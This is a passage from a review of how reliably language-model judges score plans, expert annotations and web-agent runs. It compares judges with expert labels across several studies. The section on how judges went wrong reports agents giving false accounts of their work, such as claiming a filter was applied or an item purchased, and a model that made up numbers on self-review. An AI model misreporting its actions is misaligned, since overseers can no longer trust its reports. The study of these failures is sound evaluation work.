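| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 63.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.3% | 30.1% |

The first column is a fair measure of whether a plan is usable, since one broken requirement can ruin a rota, but it is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of satisfied requirements as failed, a perfect plan with ten requirements would have an 18% chance of failing. GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 63.4% on problems with two to six requirements to 40.0% on those with 15 or more. Most of that drop is probably because the problems are harder, but some could come from accumulated judging errors.

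Twenty annotators also audited the generated problems and found that 13.85% needed corrections to their source before Zhao and colleagues could keep them. The error rate in TaskBench is similar, at 12%, but the two teams counted different kinds of fault, and Zhao and colleagues fixed the ones they found.

### When the answer key picks one reading

La Malfa and colleagues also tested their system on Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of scheduling and travel problems in ordinary English. When they inspected the answer key, they found calendar problems with several valid meeting times but only one labelled answer. They also found a questionable convention in the travel problems, where a travel day counts as a day in both cities.

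Suppose someone wants three days in Paris and three in London. The answer key counts a flight on day three towards both stays, so the trip takes five days. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count that day only towards Paris, so their trip takes six. Neither method is absurd, but a plan gets marks only if it uses the key's method.

The scores suggest that this convention has a large effect. GPT-5.4 got 5.3% of the travel problems right and Gemini 3 Flash got 98.4%. They scored 82.9% and 93.0% on one of the benchmark's two other tasks, and 85.3% and 84.4% on the other. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning trips than at planning meetings, so the gap probably reflects how each model counts days. An evaluator who saw only the travel scores would therefore misjudge the two models. Gemini 3 Flash's score shows that a model can arrive at the intended reading, whether from the wording of the problems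 or because it saw similar ones in training.

### Can a judge check a plan it could not write?

La Malfa and colleagues scored the plans by asking GPT-5-mini whether each one matched the labelled answer. They worried that a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution, since GPT-5-mini was judging plans written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

They ran the judge three times on the same plans to see how much its verdicts varied. For plans that GPT-5.4 had written without help, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates averaged 6.8 percentage points over seven tasks. It reached 12 points on meeting planning, where GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 with the PDDL system differed by only 4 points, so the verdicts vary too much to show which is better on that task. On a disguised version of the block problems, the scores were 33% and 100%, a difference too large for any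 plausible variation to reverse. Repeated runs can't reveal errors that the judge makes every time, so its total error may be larger than these ranges.

The usual reply to the objection is that checking is easier than solving. In a block problem, for example, checking a solution only requires following one list of moves, whereas finding one requires searching through many possible moves. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and block problems. GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 found a fault, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

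Having GPT-4 check its own answers made the results worse in almost every kind of problem, because it often rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. When a reliable program did the checking instead, the results improved substantially. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and kept guessing until the program accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues argue that the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one is about algorithms, and need not apply to a model that mostly retrieves something similar to what it has seen.

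*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution. It shows that for many planning problems with a regular structure, but not for planning problems in general, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones.

GPT-4 is an old model, and it was poor at both planning and checking plans. More recently, Sun and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on the same 720 plans. The true-positive rate, false-positive rate and J in the table are calculated from their published agreement, precision and recall. The second column gives the share of the benchmark's full-plan tasks that each model solved as the planner, according to Gemini 3 Pro.

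| Judge | Tasks solved as planner | Agreement with humans | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 92.2% | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 88.6% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 78.6% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 75.1% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference plan | 71.3% | 80.8% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

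A model's planning ability is only a rough guide to how well it judges plans. Qwen3-VL-235B solved about a third as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was nearly as good a judge, which gives some support to the idea that checking a plan is easier than making one. However, every judge except the one in the last row could see a reference plan. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro, a capable planner, accepted 31% of the bad plans instead of 14%.

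When given a reference plan, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected 4 of the 54 correct plans that differed from the reference and 4 of the 213 that followed it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the judge is somewhat more likely to reject a correct plan if it differs from the reference, even when instructed to accept such plans. Mistakes in a reference plan can also carry over into the judge's verdicts, which makes the human review of those plans important.

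Sun and colleagues also had six open models review and revise their own plans. Without a list of error types to look for, five of the six improved by 3 to 7 percentage points when they had written a complete plan. But five of the six got worse, mostly by 7 to 11 points, when they only had to choose the next step. In one case, a model had correctly chosen to extract numbers from some text, but on review skipped that step and made the numbers up. GPT-4 similarly tended to reject correct answers. Self-checking seems to help when the first attempt is usually wrong, as it was for the complete plans, and to hurt when it is usually right.

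The judge's errors also varied between planners. Compared with the human labels, Gemini 3 Pro's labels raised the success rate of one weak model, InternVL3.5-30B, from 31.7% to 40.0% and lowered GPT-5's from 86.7% to 85.0%. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's own rate from 78.3% to 81.7%, but several competitors' rates rose more, so this is not clear evidence of bias towards its own plans. GPT-5 stayed in first place, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 8.3 points to 3.3, a change of three plans out of about 60 per model. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two models with closer success rates.

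## How often models agree with experts on specialist judgements

Gemini 3 Pro judged plans better when it had a reference plan. Other specialist work shows a similar but larger contrast. Models that check maths solutions against a reference answer agree with trained people more than 90% of the time, but most models do no better than guessing when they predict which of two research proposals an expert will prefer.

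### Crowd workers and experts

Early enthusiasm for model-generated labels came from comparisons with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues were among several teams to report that ChatGPT could label text better and much more cheaply than experienced workers on Mechanical Turk. But Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* that these studies mainly used general tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Such tasks require no professional training, so a model's success at them is weak evidence that it could replace a specialist.

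*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of dietitians and psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

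These numbers are less precise than they look. Every figure for GPT-4's overall preferences is a multiple of 4%, which suggests each one compares GPT-4's choice with one combined expert choice on each of 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on one question per field. The 95% Wilson interval for 17 questions out of 25 runs from 48% to 83%, which includes both the rate expected from guessing and the rate at which the dietitians agreed with one another.

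Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten members of the public for each field, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time. The researchers suspect GPT-4 is closer to lay people because companies mostly use lay people's preferences to train their models. That is plausible, but with 25 questions per field, GPT-4's agreement with experts and with lay people differs by only four or five questions.

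The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would confuse or alarm a client.

### Checking against a reference answer

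A judge needs much less expertise if someone has already worked out the right answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, marked as right or wrong, and GPT-4o mini did most of the marking. Master's students in science and engineering checked its accuracy by marking 1,000 solutions from each of three problem sets, using the question and a reference answer. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% of algebra problems, 93.4% of olympiad problems and 94.8% of Chinese school problems. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.82 to 0.90.

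The students were not really experts, but they didn't need to be, because whoever wrote the reference answers had done the difficult part. Afzal and colleagues do not report how often two students agreed, so some of the remaining 5% to 9% may be the students' mistakes. The researchers still advise caution about using GPT-4o mini's labels for evaluation.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out which answer is right. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on the human preferences in MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose 350 labels record which of two answers is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on preferences and 0.88 on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, dropped from 0.47 to 0.28, and from fifth place among the judges to twentieth. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because MT-Bench also allows ties, but that can't explain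 why one model's kappa rose and the other's fell. A capable judge can often establish which answer is correct, while a weaker one may have learned only what a good answer usually looks like. An evaluator who validated Llama on preferences would therefore have greatly overestimated its ability to identify correct answers.

### Rating with explicit questions

Some judgements have no single correct answer, but experts can still say what to look for. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises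 large differences between ratings more than small ones.

The median kappa over the 21 questions was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, 0.58 between pairs of experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Gemini agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did, and apparently as much as the experts agreed with each other, though the second comparison favours Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. Comparing Gemini with a resolved label would favour it in the same way.

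Results on individual questions were more mixed. Gemini's kappa was higher than that of the typical pair of experts on ten questions, the same on one and lower on ten. It did best on whether the supporter asked questions and encouraged the other person to say more (0.86, against the experts' 0.69), and worst on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions (0.17, against 0.49). Dismissals may have been rare, which would lower both kappas, but the experts rated the same conversations as Gemini. Despite its good median, Gemini was weakest at the judgement needed to detect a companion chatbot that dismisses people's feelings.

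Experts agreed with each other most on questions about visible behaviour, such as giving advice. They agreed less when they judged whether a response communicated an understanding of someone's feelings. Gemini mostly followed the same pattern. Across the 21 questions, the experts' agreement with each other had a correlation of 0.67 with Gemini's agreement with them, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's.

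### Sorting text into specialist categories

Models can disagree with experts on specialist judgements even when they are given written guidelines. Tseng and colleagues took 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, all with expert consensus labels. They gave models each dataset's full annotation guidelines and asked them to choose a category for each item. Four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, matched the experts' labels on 64% to 69% of items on average.

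More reasoning didn't help much. When Tseng and colleagues asked those four models to think step by step, their average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did slightly better than the others, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the models misunderstood the specialist guidelines or the texts, in which case extra reasoning would start from the same misunderstanding.

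They conclude that there is a notable gap between models and human experts, but their results can't establish its size. They give no figure for how often one expert, working alone, would match the consensus. The best models would be close to expert level if that figure were 70%, but far below it if it were 95%. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

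*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judge whether a sentence from a TED talk expresses an emotion, judges a person's behaviour or assesses a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students did not reach high agreement, even after a semester of training. One senior researcher labelled 440 sentences as the reference. The models did best when scored against that researcher's labels, and their F1 score reached 0.77 after fine-tuning (further training on examples).

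This result is encouraging for model-generated labels, since the models were closer to the trained linguist than to the students. But the study had only one expert, so we can't tell how well a second one would have done. Imamovic and colleagues cite an earlier study of book reviews in which two annotators' F1 scores on the same three categories were between 0.52 and 0.59. Those annotators also had to find the relevant words in the text, which is harder than classifying a whole sentence, but their scores suggest 0.77 may not be far below what people can achieve.

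### Choosing between research proposals

Judging a research proposal requires predicting whether the work would be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with each proposal scored by four of them. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

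The initial scores were close to useless as labels. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that qualified, so they also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference.

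Baig and colleagues estimated how well another expert would do by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. Excluding ties, these scores favoured the labelled proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 were all within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%.

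Guessing on 92 independent pairs would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The pairs in *TASTE* all come from the same 50 proposals, so they are not independent and the true range is wider. One of 19 models could easily have reached 60% by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although both tests used the same pairs. The evidence that models fall short of 77% is stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 beats guessing, because all 19 models scored well below 77%.

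The 77% agreement figure may be too high, because it applies to proposals that one researcher found easy to tell apart, and because Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data. They argue that their method slightly underestimates agreement, because it compares scores from people who use the scale differently. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

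The test may also be unusually hard for models because of how Baig and colleagues made the proposals. Opus 4.6 generated many candidates for each question, and a grader using the same model helped discard the weaker ones before any researcher saw them. This would have removed many of the proposals that a model could recognise as poor, so the remaining differences in quality would more often be ones that Opus 4.6 had missed. If so, models might do better on the uneven mix of proposals that a real research group receives.

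Researchers and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Their written justifications suggest that this drove 42% of those choices. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though only 18 pairs were of this type. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

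A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. With more time, they might have agreed more often, and some of their preferences might have changed.

### What separates the cases

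The studies use different measures, so the table does not rank the tasks precisely.

| Study | Task | Human labellers | Items | Model with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | Mark a maths solution, given a reference answer | Master's students | 3,000 | 91–95% | Not reported |
| Kumar and colleagues | Rate emotional support on 21 questions | 3 communication experts | 200 | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Weighted kappa 0.58 |
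| Szymanski and colleagues | Choose the better diet advice | 10 dietitians | 25 | 64–68% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Choose the better mental-health advice | 10 psychologists | 25 | 60–64% | 72% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Sort financial, legal and biomedical text | Experts who reached consensus | 1,000 | 64–69% | Not reported |
| Imamovic and colleagues | Classify evaluative sentences | 1 senior linguist | 440 | F1 0.77 | Only one expert |
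| Baig and colleagues | Choose the better research proposal | 10 safety researchers | 92 | 60% (best model) | 77% |

The subject area is a poor predictor of how often a model will agree with experts. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, the four models matched between 84% and 87% of the labels in one legal dataset but only 43% to 47% in the other. Agreement seems to depend more on how much of the expert's work is already written down. A reference answer covers nearly all of that work, so the judge only has to compare the answer being graded with the reference. A specific criterion, such as whether the supporter asked questions, covers most of it. A judge that has to decide which of two answers is better overall also needs to know what good work in the field looks like.

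Benchmark developers can therefore have experts write criteria once and let a model apply them many times. Baig and colleagues cite OpenAI's HealthBench and GDPval as examples of tests that use expert rubrics and preferences for work that is hard to check. The good results in *Idea2Plan* and *PRBench*, where judges applied explicit criteria, fit the same explanation.

A rubric helps only if someone who doesn't already know the field could use it to settle the case. The models in *TASTE* had the same rubric as the researchers, which defines the top score as work comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher. That definition is useful to people who have read many such proposals, but it doesn't explain what makes them good. The dietitians and psychologists also had unwritten standards, such as how much information a worried client can take in. Baig and colleagues tried to convey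 the researchers' standards by giving models examples of the researchers' preferences. This helped some models but not others, and the models often used the examples to guess which techniques particular researchers liked.

Checkable facts make a judge's task easier only if the judge is able to check them, which explains why Claude Opus 4.6 did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench while Llama did the reverse. Evaluating an agent run often requires both judgements that can be checked, such as whether a file exists, and judgements that can't, such as whether a report is persuasive.

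Disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can agree with them. The alternative annotator test turns the comparison between a model and individual experts into a formal decision.

### When expert labels are not a gold standard

Experts can disagree because someone made a mistake or because the question has no settled answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better preparation could fix these problems, which caused about a third of the disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work more widely, and 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty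 and feasibility. Further checking would not show which researcher was right in these cases, at least until someone had done the research.

Researchers from different discussion pairs agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers were strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. Two people who talk may persuade each other without moving closer to everyone else, so an evaluator who measured agreement only within pairs could have overestimated the quality of the labels.

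*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) provides the clearest case of experts failing to settle a question. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never get a job. The study used 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists, which human annotators had already labelled with ten types of distortion. Where two annotators had labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel all the messages. They then took 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original labels differed, and asked three psychology experts which label they preferred, without revealing which was which.

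All three experts divided their choices almost evenly between GPT-4's labels and the original ones. They often disagreed with one another (kappa = 0.20), and one rejected both labels 45% of the time, compared with 5% and 9% for the other two. GPT-4 would have been wrong on all 101 messages if scored against the original labels, but right about as often as the original annotators if scored against any of these experts.

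Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose disputed messages, so the low agreement doesn't represent the whole dataset. One of the experts was also a co-author, although hiding the source of the labels reduces the risk of bias. The more basic problem is that many messages describe events or feelings without stating the writer's thoughts, and a therapist would normally ask more questions before naming a distortion. More experts or a better model won't produce a reliable label for a message that lacks the necessary information, so the evaluator should remove the item or add context.

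Experts can also agree with each other while measuring something other than what the evaluator cares about. For some of the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, the people who had asked for support recorded how well they felt understood. On six of nine questions, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to these reports than the experts' ratings were, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and support seekers may both be generous raters, so the closer match doesn't show that the crowd workers understood empathy better. But an evaluator who wants to know whether people feel supported should ask them, and use the experts' labels to find out whether a response follows good practice.

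### Consistency without validity

Experts are expensive and often disagree, so a model that gives the same label every time can seem more trustworthy than it is. A judge is consistent, or reliable, if it repeats its own verdicts, and valid if those verdicts reflect the quality the evaluator wants to measure. A judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly consistent, but if the order is random, it chooses the better answer only half the time.

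Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in two widely available models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeating their verdicts, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also showed the models each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%. Leaving ties aside, Qwen must have changed its preferred answer on at least 38% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemini on at least 25%. Repeating the test only in the original order would have revealed almost none of these changes.

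Swapping the order exposes one kind of bias, but other errors persist however the question is arranged. One message in the study by Sharma and colleagues came from a mother whose five-year-old daughter had reported hearing voices. When told to choose the main distortion, GPT-4 chose "personalization", which means taking undue responsibility for events, in all five runs. GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five runs. At least one of the models was therefore consistently wrong about the main label.

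Over the whole dataset, GPT-4's runs agreed with each other at a kappa of up to 0.78. Sharma and colleagues argue that consistency is a necessary first step towards valid labels in a subjective field, which is reasonable, since a label that changes at random from run to run can't be right every time. They also offer some evidence that GPT-4's labels are more useful than the human ones. A smaller model trained to predict the main distortion had an F1 score of 0.56 with GPT-4's labels and 0.38 with the human labels, and it still did better with GPT-4's after correction for chance.

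That comparison doesn't establish validity either, because Sharma and colleagues tested each model on labels from the same source as its training labels. The higher score shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. Suppose a labeller marked every message containing "never" as an overgeneralisation and every other message as free of distortions. A small model could learn that rule almost perfectly, but the labels would be of little use to a therapist.

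Agreement between different models is better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between runs of one model, but different models can also agree on a wrong label. Tseng and colleagues had three models label each item, read one another's reasons and try again, for up to two rounds. By the end the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets. Their accuracy also improved, but they still made mistakes, including on items where one of them had started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often but did not reliably move towards the correct one. An evaluator who took the final agreement as a measure of accuracy would therefore have trusted many wrong labels.

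## Expert and model labels on the same agent runs

Most of the specialist judgements discussed so far concerned texts that a person can read in a few minutes, but agent runs are much longer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical episode of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, at roughly 30 actions. The tasks in OSWorld's successor take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

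In a long run, the decisive evidence may appear on only one screen. If an agent sets the wrong search filter at the start, the total on the last page can be wrong but look plausible. The final state can also fail to show earlier damage, such as two wrong products ordered before the right one. The agent also explains its actions, so a judge reads a confident and possibly false account of the run alongside the evidence.

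### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents, all labeled by experts. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums, looking things up on the open web and using office software. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama can't process images, so it was not run on VisualWebArena, the benchmark whose tasks depend on them.

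The six experts were researchers who work on web agents. For each run, an expert reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating actions. The experts discussed ambiguous runs and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, calculates a kappa of 0.78 from the test-set runs that two experts labelled. Most runs had only one labeller, so a different expert might have changed about one in nine success labels.

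Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. Their design gives a model the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page). Two earlier designs, AER and NNetNav, use a model to caption the final screenshot or to summarise how the pages changed. They also compared the benchmarks' official rules, which are programs that check for a particular answer, address or page state.

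| Source of the verdict | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, page outline | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, page outline | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% | 0.68 |
| AER with captions | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page outline | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini, page outline | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 0.66 |
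| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 0.55 |

(The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall, given the 295 successes and 811 failures that the agents' success rates imply.)

No judge had a precision above 69.8%, and Lù and colleagues conclude that judges cannot yet reliably measure what agents can do. At least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were wrongly passed, though the paper describes this as 30% of trajectories. GPT-4o wrongly passed about 106 runs, a tenth of the total. Precision was low in large part because the agents failed nearly three-quarters of the time. If they had succeeded half the time, GPT-4o's precision would have been 86% with the same error rates.

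Precision is a sensible priority when choosing runs to train a new agent on, one of the uses Lù and colleagues have in mind, because every failed run labeled a success teaches the agent something wrong. Measuring how often agents succeed requires attention to missed successes as well as false ones. The official rules rank first by precision but last by J, because they missed 44% of the successes. For example, in one WebArena task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed, because the rule accepted only the park's name.

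On WebArena, GPT-4o agreed with the expert label on about 81% of runs, while experts agreed with each other on 89%, although the GPT-4o figure covers all four agents. GPT-4o recognised 95% of the successes on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but only 56% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer jobs.

On the other two questions, GPT-4o labeled repetition much more accurately than side effects. It caught 97% of the runs in which an agent got stuck repeating actions, and four-fifths of its warnings were right. The experts found possible side effects in only 72 runs. GPT-4o caught 66 of them, but it flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs, which makes the warning useless. A labeler can see repetition in the list of actions, but identifying a side effect requires judging what the user would mind.

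### How the judges went wrong

Lù and colleagues read through GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge and describe four common kinds. In one kind, the agent misread the screen and the judge repeated its mistake. For example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its notes that this was the right one, and the judge agreed.

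In other cases the judge accepted an agent's false claim. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge's reasoning described the filter as applied. The judge also overlooked parts of requests. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box but only put it in the basket, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The judge sometimes misinterpreted actions as well. One agent found the requested driving time but reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

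In the first two kinds, the judge accepted the agent's account of what had happened. Another experiment in the paper suggests how much a judge can depend on that account. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 61.5% when it saw the outline of the final page and 64.5% when it saw the screenshot. With only the agent's actions and reasoning, its precision was still 60.7%. Its recall was lower without the page (73.9%, against 86.1% with the outline), so seeing the page helped the judge recognise successes but did little to stop it from passing failures.

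Lù and colleagues don't count how often each kind of mistake occurred, so misleading accounts may stand out without being common. In another study, Li randomly added coding agents' final messages to what several newer judges saw, and found that the judges didn't pass a larger share of failed work. A final message is only part of an agent's account, and code is easier to inspect than a web page that the judge can't see. But the result suggests that me-too agreement with the agent is a weakness of particular judges and inputs, not of all judges.

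Li also reanalysed the AgentRewardBench test runs to see which agents' failures the judges tended to pass. All 15 label sources (14 judges and the official rules) passed Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Llama's less often, by 6.7 points. Claude had the highest success rate and Llama the lowest, so a stronger agent's failures may simply look more like successes. Four agents are too few to establish this (p = 0.17), but Li found the same pattern among 35 coding agents with software tests as the reference.

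Some failures were also more convincing regardless of which agent produced them. The judges passed 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Many failures in the second group may have been near misses, though Li points out that the number of other agents that solved a task doesn't directly measure how close the failing agent came.

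### Which agent came first

The three sources of labels give noticeably different pictures of the same agents. These are the success rates on the test runs:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

Using all 1,302 runs, Huang (2026) found in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that GPT-4o mini overstated the agents' success by 7.9 points, while the official rules understated it by 8.6. GPT-4o mini's labels also put GPT-4o first instead of Claude, which ranked first under the experts' labels. When GPT-4o labeled the runs, the agents stayed in the experts' order, but Qwen's success rate rose by 9 points and Llama's barely rose.

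The experts' labels barely separate the two agents. Each attempted 351 tasks, and Claude succeeded on 119 (a raw rate of 33.9%) and GPT-4o on 115 (32.8%). Only tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't can show a difference between them. The strongest evidence compatible with a lead of four would be four such tasks, all solved by Claude. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win all four with probability 1/8. Any other split, such as 44 tasks to 40, is weaker evidence. The gap therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither can the five-run gap in the test set.

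Huang's adjusted comparison points the same way. It leaves out VisualWebArena, which Llama did not attempt, and gives equal weight to the remaining groups of tasks. Claude's success rate is then 30.0% (95% interval 25.0% to 35.6%) and GPT-4o's is 27.6% (22.0% to 33.5%). The gap is wider partly because GPT-4o did better than Claude on VisualWebArena. Huang classes two of the six pairs of agents as too close to call, without naming them, and this pair has the smallest gap of the six. (Huang reports that most of the close rankings on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, are unresolved too.)

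A few ordinary errors are enough to swap two agents that are four or five runs apart, so GPT-4o mini's ranking need not reflect favouritism towards another OpenAI model. GPT-4o put Claude first when it was the judge, and Li found that the judges treated GPT-4o's runs much like other agents' runs.

The official rules made a worse mistake than the model-generated labels in this data set. They ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts had GPT-4o ahead by 9 points, or 27 of the 300 test tasks. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, whereas the model-generated labels reversed a difference that the experts' labels can't establish. GPT-4o may have phrased more of its answers in ways that the rules did not cover.

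### Runs that the rules had failed

Dong and colleagues looked more closely at what such rules reject, using 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled every run as a real failure, a success that the benchmark had wrongly failed, a broken task or unclear. For real failures, they also gave a cause. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed.

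In the final labels, 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. The benchmark had rejected a success in 16 cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. One OSWorld task, for example, asked about the battery on a virtual machine that had none. Wrongly rejected successes made up 10.7% of the failures. The experts' labels in AgentRewardBench imply a similar share, about 14%, among runs that the rules marked as failures. Dong and colleagues did not examine any recorded successes, so their study can't show how often the benchmarks count a failure as a success.

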